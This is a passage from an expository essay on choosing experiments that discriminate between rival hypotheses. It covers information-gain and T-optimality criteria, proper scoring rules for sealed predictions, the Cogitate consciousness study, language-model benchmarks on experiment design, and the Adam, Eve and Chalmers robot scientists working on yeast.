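The sum runs over every pair of models, and pᵢ and pⱼ are their current probabilities. I(i, j) is the average of log₂ [P(y | Hᵢ) / P(y | Hⱼ)] when Hᵢ is true, or roughly how strongly a typical result would favour Hᵢ over Hⱼ. In the yeast example with 10 percent errors, the bracket equals 5.07 for any pair that a nutrient separates and 0 for any pair that it doesn't. Anthranilate separates H1 from H2 and H1 from H3, so D = (1/8 + 1/8) × 5.07 = 1.27. Indole separates H1 from H3 and H2 from H3, so D = (1/8 + 1/16) × 5.07 = 0.95. Both figures are more than double the true gains, though they put the nutrients in the right order. With perfect readings, D is infinite for both nutrients, so it can't rank them.

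Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, found it strange to maximise an upper bound when a lower one would at least guarantee a minimum. They also warned that D can favour experiments that give a lot of information about hypotheses which earlier data have almost excluded. Even so, D did well in their simulations. In one, the task was to find which of twelve coins came up heads 45 percent of the time, when the others did so 50 percent of the time. Choosing coins at random took 24,206 tosses on average. Maximising D would have led to the same tosses as a rival method by the statistician Herman Chernoff, which took 6,060. On this problem, both methods reduce to tossing the coin that currently looks most likely to be the odd one.

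According to Olofsson's group, Michalik and colleagues also complain that such criteria reward "lumping", where an experiment separates one group of models from another but not the models within each group. Anthranilate lumps H2 and H3 together in this way. Whether lumping is a fault depends on the experimenter's aim, because splitting the models cleanly into two groups can be more useful than partly separating all of them.

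Atkinson and Fedorov took a different approach in 1975 with T-optimality, which doesn't use probabilities for the models. In the account of Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, the experimenter provisionally takes one model as true, with definite values for its parameters (the adjustable numbers in its equation). The rival may then adjust its own parameters to fit as well as it can. For measurements at several settings x, the criterion is

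T = min Σ w(x) [η₁(x, θ₁) − η₂(x, θ₂)]²

where η₂ is the prediction of the model taken as true, θ₂ its fixed parameters, η₁ the rival's prediction, and w(x) the share of the measurements made at setting x. The minimum is over the rival's parameters θ₁, and the best design is the one that makes this minimum as large as possible. In other words, it leaves the rival the least room to imitate the truth. *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* (2026) notes that if T is zero, the design cannot tell the two models apart.

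For example, let the true curve be y = x², with x between −1 and 1, and let the rival be any straight line. An experimenter who measures only at the two ends gets y = 1 both times. The flat line y = 1 fits perfectly, so T is zero however many measurements there are. If half the measurements are at x = 0 and a quarter at each end, the best-fitting line is y = 1/2, which misses by 1/2 at all three points, and T is 1/4, the highest value any design can reach.

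T-optimality requires the experimenter to say in advance which model is true, but *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) cites work showing that this is often unclear. One remedy is to compute the criterion assuming each model in turn is true, then combine the results.

### Unknown numbers inside a hypothesis

T-optimality also needs the parameters of the true model, which the experimenter rarely knows before the experiment. Two curves from biochemistry show how much this can matter. The Michaelis–Menten curve, the standard model of how an enzyme's speed depends on the amount of its raw material, rises and levels off. The EMAX curve has the same shape plus a baseline. Dette and colleagues calculated the best design for a baseline of −1/4, then supposed that the real baseline was −1. For some values of another parameter, the design achieved less than 15 percent of the best possible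 T. They propose averaging T over the plausible parameter values, or choosing the design with the highest worst-case efficiency.

Expected information gain deals with unknown parameters by averaging over them, which is sound but expensive. The yeast hypotheses have no adjustable numbers as they stand. But suppose the mutation in H3 is leaky, so that the last enzyme keeps some unknown fraction θ of its activity. H3 then no longer predicts "no growth" on indole. It predicts a different amount of growth for each value of θ, and the entry in the table becomes

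P(y | H3, e) = ∫ P(y | H3, θ, e) p(θ | H3) dθ

which is the probability of result y averaged over every possible leak, weighted by how plausible each one is. The calculation needs such an average for every hypothesis, every result and every candidate experiment. When the results are continuous, a computer usually has to simulate many of them and, for each one, run a second round of simulation to find its probability. A thousand simulated results with a hundred parameter values each already make 100,000 evaluations for a single experiment. Because of this nesting, by Rainforth and colleagues' figures, cutting the typical error tenfold takes about a thousand times the computing, where an ordinary simulated average would need a hundred times. Newer methods get close to the ordinary rate, for instance by training a model once to approximate the inner average. In 2018 Olofsson and colleagues could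 still write that finding the best next experiment might take days or weeks, often about as long as running it.

An experiment's usefulness also depends on what its information is about. Fotias (2026), in *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability*, describes four hypotheses, numbered 0 to 3, and a hidden condition that also takes a value from 0 to 3. The result of the experiment is the sum of the two, starting again from 0 after 3. Someone who knew the hidden condition could work out the right hypothesis from the result. Otherwise, they couldn't use a result of 0 to rule out any hypothesis, because each is compatible with it under some condition. If all sixteen combinations are equally probable, the experiment gives 2 bits of information about the combination and none about the hypothesis. Fotias proposes ranking experiments by how few hypotheses they are expected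 to leave, with a limit on the risk of ruling out the true one.

### One step at a time or planned ahead

Most programs choose the experiment with the highest expected gain, run it, update the probabilities and repeat. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) calls this greedy or myopic design, because it ignores what each experiment makes possible later. This does no harm in the yeast example, where the greedy choice is to start with anthranilate. That order takes 1.5 experiments on average, compared with 1.75 when starting with indole, and both orders gain 1.5 bits in total.

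Greedy choice fails when the useful first step gives no information about the hypotheses in dispute. For example, one of ten unlabelled bottles might contain anthranilate and the other nine water, with a chemical test available to show which is which. The test gives 0 bits of information about the mutant. Feeding the mutant from a random bottle gives about 0.05 bits, so a greedy program does that, and then probably does it again. A program that looked two steps ahead would identify the anthranilate first, then gain a whole bit by feeding it to the mutant. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proves the same point for a diagnostic task in which one test reveals only the context, and the context determines which other tests are informative.

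In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), the first action had an expected gain of exactly zero in every test environment. In one of them, the rival models differed only after someone pulled two different arms of a simulated gambling machine in the right order. The greedy rule never separated the models, but a search through all the sequences did. The number of histories in such a search grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible actions and two possible results at each step, looking five steps ahead means considering 20⁵, or 3.2 million, histories. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) shows that no fixed number of steps is enough for every problem, because it is always possible to construct a case that needs one more step of preparation.

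Rainforth and colleagues describe a way to avoid much of this work during the experiment. A neural network is trained beforehand on simulated experiments to maximise the total gain over the whole series, and it then picks each real experiment almost instantly. In many ordinary problems the greedy rule is good enough. It is guaranteed to be near-optimal when tests have diminishing returns, meaning that no test becomes more valuable as other results come in. The bottles don't meet that condition, and neither does any experiment that needs an instrument nobody has built yet.

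### What a high score shows

Lindley wanted a measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision, and the two purposes can call for different experiments. Suppose H2 and H3 are the only rivals left and are equally probable. One assay gives a reliable answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise no answer. Another always gives an answer, but 15 percent of its answers are wrong. The first gains 0.6 bits on average and the second 0.39. But someone who must choose a hypothesis, guessing if necessary, will be right 80 percent of the time with the first assay and 85 percent with the second. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) makes this criticism of Box and Hill's criterion. Statisticians also don't agree on what should count as a valid measure of information, according to Ginebra's *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*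 (2007). *Modeling the Modeler* (2024) derives the entropy measure from a set of axioms. One of them, a preference for experiments whose results are about equally probable, is reasonable but not logically required.

Whichever measure the experimenter uses, the result depends on the priors, the assumed error rate and the hypotheses included. Changing the priors can reverse the ranking of indole and anthranilate. An experimenter who assumes 10 percent errors when the true rate is 25 percent will expect more than twice the information that anthranilate can deliver. The calculation also cannot account for a hypothesis the experimenter has left out. Adding a fourth hypothesis, that the strain is dead, with a probability of 10 percent raises tryptophan from 0 bits to 0.47, because it is now the positive control for that possibility.

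Once the inputs are in place, a program can find the maximum, as Adam's did, and a spreadsheet is enough for the yeast example. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, say that every problem of this kind needs a model to simulate what the candidate experiments might show. In the yeast example, that model is the nine entries of the prediction table. Those entries and the priors contain all the biology. Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) divides the work the same way. A language model proposes new hypotheses when the current ones fit badly, while ordinary numerical code weighs them against the data and chooses each experiment by an approximation to expected information gain. The language model may therefore deserve credit for the hypotheses, but not for good choices of experiment.

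A high score is therefore evidence of understanding only to the extent that the system supplied the inputs itself and got them right. Suppose a system believes, through a confusion between making tryptophan and using it, that a strain without the last enzyme can't use tryptophan. The tryptophan column of its table shows growth, growth and no growth. Its arithmetic is correct, and gives tryptophan a gain of 0.81 bits, the same as indole's true gain, but tryptophan's true gain is zero. An examiner who scores the choice against an expert's table will catch the error if the system picks tryptophan, but not if it picks anthranilate, which still has the highest gain at 1 bit. In that case, the examiner would have to see the system's own table to find the mistake.

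## Stating each hypothesis's prediction before the result

To catch a mistaken prediction table, an examiner has to see the table before the experiment, because once the plates are out of the incubator anyone can write down that H2 predicted growth. The usual solution is to make the system commit itself first:

1. The system lists the rival hypotheses and gives each one a prior.
2. For the experiment it proposes, it enters the probability of each possible result under each hypothesis.
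3. It states which result would count against which hypothesis.
4. The examiner seals the table by keeping a dated copy that the system can't change.
5. A laboratory runs the experiment, and the examiner grades the entries against the result.

Suppose the system proposes indole, and the plate reader is wrong 10 percent of the time. A correct table lists the probability of a growth reading as 0.9 under H1 and H2, and 0.1 under H3. A growth reading would count against H3, and a no-growth reading would count against H1 and H2. With priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the overall probability of a growth reading is 0.7.

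### Grading a probability

One reading can't show that a forecast of 70 percent was right or wrong, but an average over many forecasts can show which of two systems forecasts better. The grade should come from a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The penalty is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A system that believes growth has a 70 percent chance can expect these penalties:

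| Reported probability of growth | Penalty if growth | Penalty if no growth | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when the report is honest (p = q). The plain distance between p and y isn't a proper penalty, though it looks just as reasonable. Under that rule, a system that believes the probability is 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

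Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, sets the penalty at −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the result that occurred. If the indole plate shows growth, the penalty is 0.15 bits for the H2 row and 3.32 for the H3 row. The difference, 3.17, is log₂ of 9, the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of H2 against H3. Scoring the rows this way is therefore the same as updating on the result. A system that gives a result zero probability gets an infinite penalty if that result occurs, even if a contaminated well produced it.

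### What a sealed table catches and what it misses

A vague prediction such as "indole should affect growth" fits almost any measurement. It can't go into the table because every cell needs a probability for a definite result. A system can still hedge by entering 0.5 everywhere, which guarantees a Brier penalty of 0.25, but this makes all its rows identical, so by its own figures the experiment doesn't discriminate between the hypotheses.

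The seal also stops a system from changing a prediction to suit the result. Suppose the system favours H2 and the strain fails to grow on indole. The system may suggest that the dose was toxic, and it may be right. But its sealed entry gave growth a probability of 0.9 under H2, so H2 gets a penalty of 0.81, which weakens it relative to H3. The toxic-dose explanation then becomes a new row in the table and needs its own test.

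Sealing a prediction does not correct a wrong derivation, even a confident one. A system might swap two of the indole entries, so that its table gives growth a probability of 0.1 under H2 and 0.9 under H3. Because H2 and H3 have equal priors, its overall forecast of growth is still 70 percent. If the strain really lacks the last enzyme and fails to grow, the forecast gets a penalty of 0.49, the same as with the correct table. But the correct table raises H3 to 75 percent, while the swapped one wrongly raises H2 to 75 percent.

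The mistake doesn't show in the overall forecast because the forecast averages over the rows. An examiner can grade the rows separately by running strains whose missing enzyme is already known. A strain without the last enzyme would probably fail to grow on indole, in which case the correct H3 entry would get a penalty of 0.01 and the swapped one 0.81. A system could still have copied a perfect table from a textbook. Much of science also has no known cases to run; for example, no brain is known to work by one theory of consciousness and not another.

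### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists who study consciousness had a good reason to commit themselves in advance. Mudrik (2025) cites a finding that the methods of a study predict which theory it will support, whatever its result. They also had many theories and little success in eliminating any. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), the Templeton World Charity Foundation set out to change that in about 2018 with a series of "adversarial collaborations", in which supporters of rival theories design a test together. The first, named Cogitate, compared two theories:

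- Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. A sudden amplification, or "ignition", accompanies the broadcast, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a leading part in it.
- Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the power of a network to influence itself. Its supporters think the network is mostly at the back of the brain.

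*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan in February 2023, four months before the first results became public. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. Researchers with no stake in either theory showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors outside the head, or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull. Both sides had agreed on three predictions and on what would count as failure.

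| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Mostly at the back; prefrontal data add nothing | In prefrontal cortex too | Category in both places; orientation clear only at the back; prefrontal data added nothing |
| What happens while the image stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal ignition when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; prefrontal response at the start but not at the end |
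| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Visual areas with prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither pattern, by the agreed measure |

The most serious problem for workspace theory was the missing second ignition. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses at both the start and the end of the image. The same analysis did find that pattern at 10 electrodes elsewhere, mainly in visual areas, which served as a positive control. The main problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony. Its prediction about duration passed, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the image lasted, and information about orientation faded after half a second.

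The researchers found that prefrontal data did not improve the decoding of what people saw. Both theories were compatible with this result, so, like growth on tryptophan, it could not help to choose between them. An improvement would have counted against integrated information theory.

Supporters of integrated information theory took the results as evidence that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They suggested that the synchrony was missed because too few electrodes were in the right places, or that it might occur at lower frequencies. Coverage was thin, with 12 electrodes in the early visual areas and 472 in prefrontal cortex. But the sealed prediction was for the gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms, so synchrony at lower frequencies is a new prediction that needs its own test. For the rival theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global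 neuronal workspace’* counts the ignition after the image appears as a success. It gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, while Ferrante and colleagues give it as 300 to 500, a difference that a public record at least lets outsiders notice.

Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) points out that the predictions were about where in the brain each theory locates its mechanism, and did not test the theories' core claims. A supporter can therefore give up the location and keep the theory, as Duhem would have expected. Other theories also make some of the same predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the more important lesson is about the measurements. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked for a formal way to combine evidence of different weights.

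It would have helped if each side had stated its predictions as probabilities. A side that gave the second ignition a 95 percent chance would have received a Brier penalty (the squared error of the forecast) of 0.90 when it did not appear, and a side that gave it 60 percent would have received 0.36. A pass-or-fail criterion treats both the same. The next round is already under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

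### Forecasting real experiments

Language models can make forecasts like these in large numbers. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers published after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the results in training. For each question, the model is given a description of the set-up and the measurements and has to predict the result. The 15 models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time, and human experts about 20 percent. The models did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on numerical ones. Background notes written by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but the models' own notes usually lowered it.

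The bigger difference between experts and models was in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Experts were right about 5 percent of the time on questions they judged impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they judged answerable. Models were right only about 20 percent of the time even when they said they were very confident. A proper scoring rule penalizes that overconfidence heavily. If "very confident" means 90 percent, a forecaster who is right 20 percent of the time has an average Brier penalty of 0.65, compared with 0.16 for an equally accurate forecaster who states 20 percent. The model results are for models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and later models may well do better.

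SciPredict's questions are only about what happened in the real system, so a model with a good score might still be unable to choose an experiment that discriminates between rival hypotheses. The same is true of the oracle that Krenn and colleagues imagined.

### Twenty rival mechanisms

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) directly tests language models on rival hypotheses. In each of its 200 simulated reactions, a catalyst helps turn a starting material, the substrate, into a product. Each reaction follows one of 20 candidate mechanisms, and the model has the full list. The mechanisms differ in, for example, whether the catalyst has to be activated first, whether two catalyst molecules pair up, or how the catalyst stops working.

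The model gets five experiments. In each one, it chooses the starting concentrations of substrate, catalyst and product, and the simulation generates noisy measurements at six time points. A separate program fits every mechanism to all the data so far, and the model then sees how well each one fits. A run counts as correct if the true mechanism fits best at the end. The model never has to name the mechanism, so accuracy depends on how informative its experiments were.

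The researchers compared ten models with two baselines that know nothing about chemistry. One spreads its five experiments evenly over the permitted range, and the data it collected identified the right mechanism 46.5 percent of the time. The other, Bayesian optimisation, learns from the feedback which conditions seem to reduce uncertainty, and reached 42.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 52. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, at 47 percent each, were no better than spreading the experiments evenly, and the other five models were lower still. A program that simulated every mechanism under 100 possible conditions and picked the one with the highest approximate expected information gain did best of all. (Stronger language models have come out since.)

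To find out where the weaker models went wrong, Kuroki and colleagues graded four steps in 1,200 reasoning traces, the thinking the models wrote out before each experiment. Two language models scored each step 0, 1 or 2, and neither judge's scores for its own traces counted.

- Belief update: does the trace list the mechanisms that the latest fits support?
- Hypothesis discrimination: does it identify how those mechanisms differ, down to individual reaction steps?
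- Experiment design: does the proposed experiment directly probe one of those differences?
- Predictive reasoning: does it say what each mechanism would produce in that experiment?

Nearly all the models did well at updating beliefs, and most could explain how the mechanisms differ. They varied much more in experiment design and prediction. The rank correlation with final accuracy was 0.92 for design and 0.74 for prediction, where 1 means identical rankings. With only ten models, these figures are rough, and the 95 percent interval for prediction runs from 0.22 to 0.96.

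Two chemists from the researchers' laboratory marked 60 of the traces without knowing which model had written them. For prediction, their rankings of the models correlated well with the judges' (0.86 and 0.92). For design, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.58, and the lower one is compatible with no agreement. The two chemists also agreed less with each other about design (0.60) than about prediction (0.94). The marks for design are therefore less certain, although design is the step most closely associated with success.

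Two traces about the same reaction show what the marks mean. Both list the same leading candidates. In M6 the catalyst switches permanently into an active form, in M8 the switch is reversible, in M7 the catalyst needs a second molecule of substrate, and in M3 two catalyst molecules pair up. In one trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed using very little substrate, no more than the amount of catalyst. Under M7 the first binding step would use up the substrate and the reaction would stall, while under M6 or M8 the reaction would continue. The judges gave this trace full marks.

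Mistral Large 3 correctly explained how M6 differs from M8, then proposed adding product to see whether the reaction would "reset" under M8. But in M8 a different molecule, a ligand, reverses the activation, so adding product doesn't test the difference directly. The trace's only prediction was that product might affect M8 and not M6, with no description of what the measurements would look like. Mistral got 1 point each for design and prediction. The correct answer was M6. Gemini's experiment could provide evidence against M7, but it wouldn't distinguish M6 from M8, much as anthranilate doesn't distinguish H2 from H3.

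To test whether weak predictions were holding the models back, the researchers wrote a new prompt that spelled out all four steps and required a contrasting prediction for each leading candidate. Prediction scores rose for all nine models they could retest, but the models didn't choose measurably better experiments. Accuracy fell for seven and rose for two, with changes between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero.

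This could happen because the judges never check a prediction against a result. They reward specificity, so a precise but false prediction can get full marks, and sealing the prediction doesn't catch that error. A simulation can catch it by running the proposed experiment under each of the 20 mechanisms and grading every row of the model's table with a proper scoring rule. A laboratory could do the same with known yeast strains.

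Grading the rows would also help explain another result. Kuroki and colleagues hid the mechanism descriptions from two models, leaving only the labels M1 to M20 and the feedback on how well each fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 44 percent, while that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models, went from 61 to 60.5. Without the descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have worked out what any label predicted, so it must have found informative conditions some other way, perhaps by combining general knowledge of how reactions behave with the feedback. It may still have reasoned from the mechanisms when it could see them, but its accuracy alone is not evidence that it did.

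## Robot scientists and hypotheses supplied by people

It is hard to tell how Gemini 3.1 Pro found its informative conditions. The robot scientists from Aberystwyth University in Wales are easier to judge because people wrote the rules their programs follow, so anyone can trace each part of a choice of experiment to whoever supplied it. Two of these robots worked on yeast. A semi-automated one carried out the 2004 study of the tryptophan pathway. Its successor, Adam, went into service at the end of 2005, as Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. Adam repeated the 2004 study with slightly better results, then moved on to unanswered questions.

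### From a model to an experiment

The predictions came from a logical model of yeast metabolism, a list of facts about which gene codes for which enzyme and which compounds each enzyme converts. The 2004 robot had a small model of one pathway. Whelan and King (2008), in *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*, describe a much larger model with 940 known genes, 1,087 reactions and 821 compounds. They took these from a published map of yeast metabolism and from KEGG, a public database of pathways. The map's makers estimated that one person needs about a year to find all the reactions of a single organism.

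The program predicts whether a mutant will grow in four steps:

1. It lists the compounds in the medium, plus some that people have marked as always present in the cell.
2. It deletes the reactions that can't happen without the missing gene.
3. It runs every remaining reaction whose ingredients are on the list, adds the products, and repeats this until nothing new appears.
4. It predicts growth if the list now includes every compound that people have marked as essential.

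The model ignores quantities and rates. When Whelan and King used it to predict which genes yeast can't live without, its accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a rule that always predicts growth. The model beat that rule at predicting growth in a medium of known composition, but only under two of three definitions of poor growth.

In the 2004 study, a program also produced the hypotheses. It received the pathway with the gene's role left blank and filled the blank with statements of the form "this gene codes for that enzyme". Another program then chose an experiment by its expected cost. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, Ross King, who led the project, gives the aim as minimising the expected cost of eliminating all but one hypothesis. For a hypothesis set H, that cost is

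EC(H) = min [C(t) + P(growth | t) × EC(H₊) + P(no growth | t) × EC(H₋)]

The minimum is over the available experiments t. C(t) is the price of the chemicals, and H₊ and H₋ are the hypotheses that remain after growth and after no growth. EC is zero once only one hypothesis remains. In the yeast example, this calculation favoured starting with anthranilate. The calculation soon becomes impractical, because there are about 147 million orders in which to run five experiments out of 45, so the program used an approximation. The robot ran the chosen experiment, the program eliminated the hypotheses that the result contradicted, and the cycle repeated.

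### Rediscovering a known pathway

The robot had to work out the functions of eight genes that biologists already understood. Aberystwyth University could obtain only nine of the pathway's 22 compounds. Adding these one or two at a time gave 45 possible experiments per gene, or 360 in all, which would have taken the robot more than 180 days. The researchers allowed at most five rounds, about ten days' work, because that had been enough for most of the genes in simulations.

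*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* compares the program with two simpler strategies, choosing experiments at random and always choosing the cheapest one left. The paper reports that the program cut costs about 100-fold relative to the random strategy and 3-fold relative to the cheapest-first strategy.

Most of the 100-fold saving could come from never buying one nutrient, phosphoenolpyruvate, which requires no knowledge of biology. It cost more than 900 times as much as anthranilate. A fifth of the possible experiments include it, and it makes up nearly nine tenths of the average price of a random experiment. The cheapest-choice strategy also avoids it, so the 3-fold saving over that strategy is better evidence of the value of comparing predictions. If a pair costs the sum of its parts, the cheapest-choice strategy buys anthranilate first,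 then phenylpyruvate, then the two together. Phenylpyruvate is a precursor of a different amino acid, so the second and third purchases would not help separate H1, H2 and H3.

The paper also calls the program's performance "competitive with human performance". People may have reached that level by thinking about enzymes, while the program did so by minimising a sum. If both did about equally well, we can't tell from a good score on this task which method produced it.

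Even the best choices left some genes ambiguous. Three of the eight ended up with a single enzyme, and a fourth with two versions of the same one. The other four each kept three or four candidates because the nutrients needed to narrow them further were unavailable. TRP1 and TRP4, for example, code for different enzymes in the middle of the pathway, but the best available answer for both was the same list of three. Grading only the final answer would therefore penalize the chooser for ambiguity caused by the missing nutrients.

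### What Adam found

Adam's best-known results, published in 2009, came from hypotheses that weren't rivals. They concern "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed yeast had but hadn't matched to a gene. One was 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. Adam's database had one gene for it, from the rat. A search for similar sequences found three yeast genes, and each gave rise to the hypothesis that it codes for the enzyme. All three hypotheses could be true at once, since several genes can code for enzymes that do the same job.

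Adam then chose the nutrients by a fixed rule. According to Aberystwyth University, it used every one in stock that was within two reactions of the orphan enzyme in the model. It grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, each with and without the nutrient, in 24 wells per combination. If the hypothesis was right, the nutrient should affect the two strains differently. Adam didn't compare the predictions of rival hypotheses or consider prices when choosing nutrients. Later accounts tend to obscure this. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, for instance, describes the orphan-enzyme work as if the robot had chosen its experiments to minimise cost.

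Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Sparkes and colleagues report that it confirmed 12 with high confidence, and that a literature search found support for six others. King counts 12 new conclusions, seven that were already known, and one, about the supposed glutaminase, that appears to be wrong. The effects were mostly small, which helps explain why biologists had missed them. Of the 20 genes, 14 have a related copy elsewhere in the genome, which may make up for the loss of the gene.

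King tested some of the conclusions directly by purifying the proteins from the three transaminase genes, and found that all of them catalyzed the right reaction (Yong 2009, *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist*). This is good evidence, but only for one enzyme, and KEGG had already linked one of the three genes to that enzyme. The other new conclusions rest on growth measurements. Two years after publication, King knew of no outside group that had tried to reproduce them. The search also seems to have missed a gene. *Evolutionary origin and functional diversification of aminotransferases* lists ARO9, which was not among Adam's three candidates, as another yeast gene whose enzyme acts on the same compound.

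### Eve and the search for useful compounds

King's group built a second robot, Eve, to look for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King's survey of August 2026, contrasts Adam's work, which was organised mainly around competing hypotheses, with Eve's, which puts more emphasis on searching efficiently through many possible compounds. Eve uses each batch of results to help choose which compounds to test next.

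The best experiment for one aim can be useless for the other. If the goal is only to make the yeast mutant grow, tryptophan is the safest choice because it works under all three hypotheses, but for the same reason it can't distinguish between them. A search like Eve's can therefore succeed without showing why the winning compound works.

### Language models join the robots

King's current group, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has since connected an updated Eve to language-model agents (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*). The hypotheses came from a logic program and a regression, not from the language model. The program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and the regression linked these patterns to measured levels of amino acids. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, for example that cells with less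 arginine resist caffeine better. For each amino acid under study, the system selected the hypothesis with the highest weight.

An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o then designed the tests. One agent drafted several plans, a second picked the best, and a third turned it into instructions for the robots. People reviewed the plans for safety, prepared stock solutions and carried some plates between machines.

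In most experiments, the robots grew yeast under a chemical stress and added the nutrient named in the hypothesis. The last row below uses data from an earlier experiment.

| Nutrient and stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Specific to that nutrient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | lower | lower | yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | lower | lower | yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | lower | higher | no |
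| Glutamine, acetic acid | higher | lower | no |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | lower | higher | yes |
| Arginine, lithium | higher | unclear | no |
| Proline, lactic acid | higher | unclear | no |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | higher | higher | yes |
| Proline, formic acid | lower | unclear | no |

Three of the nine predictions were correct about the direction of the effect. Six experiments showed a clear effect, and half of those went in the predicted direction. Chance would produce the same result on average, but six experiments are too few to judge the method. Only the caffeine hypothesis passed every check, including the check that the added nutrient had built up inside the cells. In the spermine experiment, the effect appeared without a clear build-up of glutamate, so some other compound may be responsible.

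The controls in the last column of the table come closest to separating rival hypotheses. Every plan included a second amino acid that the regression had not linked to the stress. For acetic acid this was leucine, which slowed growth about as much as the same dose of glutamine did. That counts against an effect specific to glutamine and in favour of one shared by several amino acids. These controls came from a fixed rule, not from GPT-4o. Brunnsåker and colleagues leave selection for information gain to future work. They also found that the language models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong when a hypothesis combined several conditions, although models have improved a lot since GPT-4o.

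In Chalmers' announcement of the study, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), one of the researchers says the system can "iteratively refine its understanding". The study has one example of this. A regression on the first formic-acid experiment ranked the compounds in the cells by how well they predicted growth. The refinement consisted only of taking the highest-ranked compound in stock, aminoadipate, as the next hypothesis. Aminoadipate did partly protect the yeast, which is a useful result.

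### What is left for the choice to show

Yong states the deflationary view of Adam: "the answers were effectively hidden in the information it was programmed with." The case for this view is strong in the rediscovery task, where people supplied the pathway, the nutrients, their prices and the rule for predicting growth. People also restricted the form of Adam's hypotheses. Gower and colleagues explain that each hypothesis had to link one gene to one class of enzyme, and that a deliberately sparse model ensured that the robot could test every hypothesis it produced. Given all this, the program could choose experiments by calculation, without understanding yeast. On this view, a good choice of experiment is evidence that the people understood the pathway and that the arithmetic was right.

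Yong's sentence goes too far as a claim about discovery. Adam's database yielded the glutaminase hypothesis through the same kind of search as the transaminase ones, and only experiments could show which were right. A machine can produce new information without understanding it, as a thermometer can.

The usual reply is that human scientists inherit their hypotheses too. King borrows Alan Turing's argument that programmers shouldn't get all the credit for what their machines find, just as teachers don't get all the credit for their pupils' discoveries. A geneticist who feeds anthranilate to a mutant learned about the pathway, and the idea of a gene, from other people's work. If inheriting hypotheses ruled out scientific understanding, it would rule it out for nearly all working scientists.

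This reply shows that inheriting hypotheses doesn't rule out understanding them, but it doesn't show that Adam understood them. The geneticist had to turn a textbook's sentences into predictions herself, whereas Adam came with a rule that already did so. She can also use the same knowledge in other ways, such as explaining the result to a student or suspecting that the textbook is wrong, while Adam's model only predicts whether yeast should grow. King's survey lists inventing concepts that the designers never specified as an unsolved problem for machines. Requiring this would be a harsh standard, though, since most human scientists rarely do it either.

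### A ledger of who supplied what

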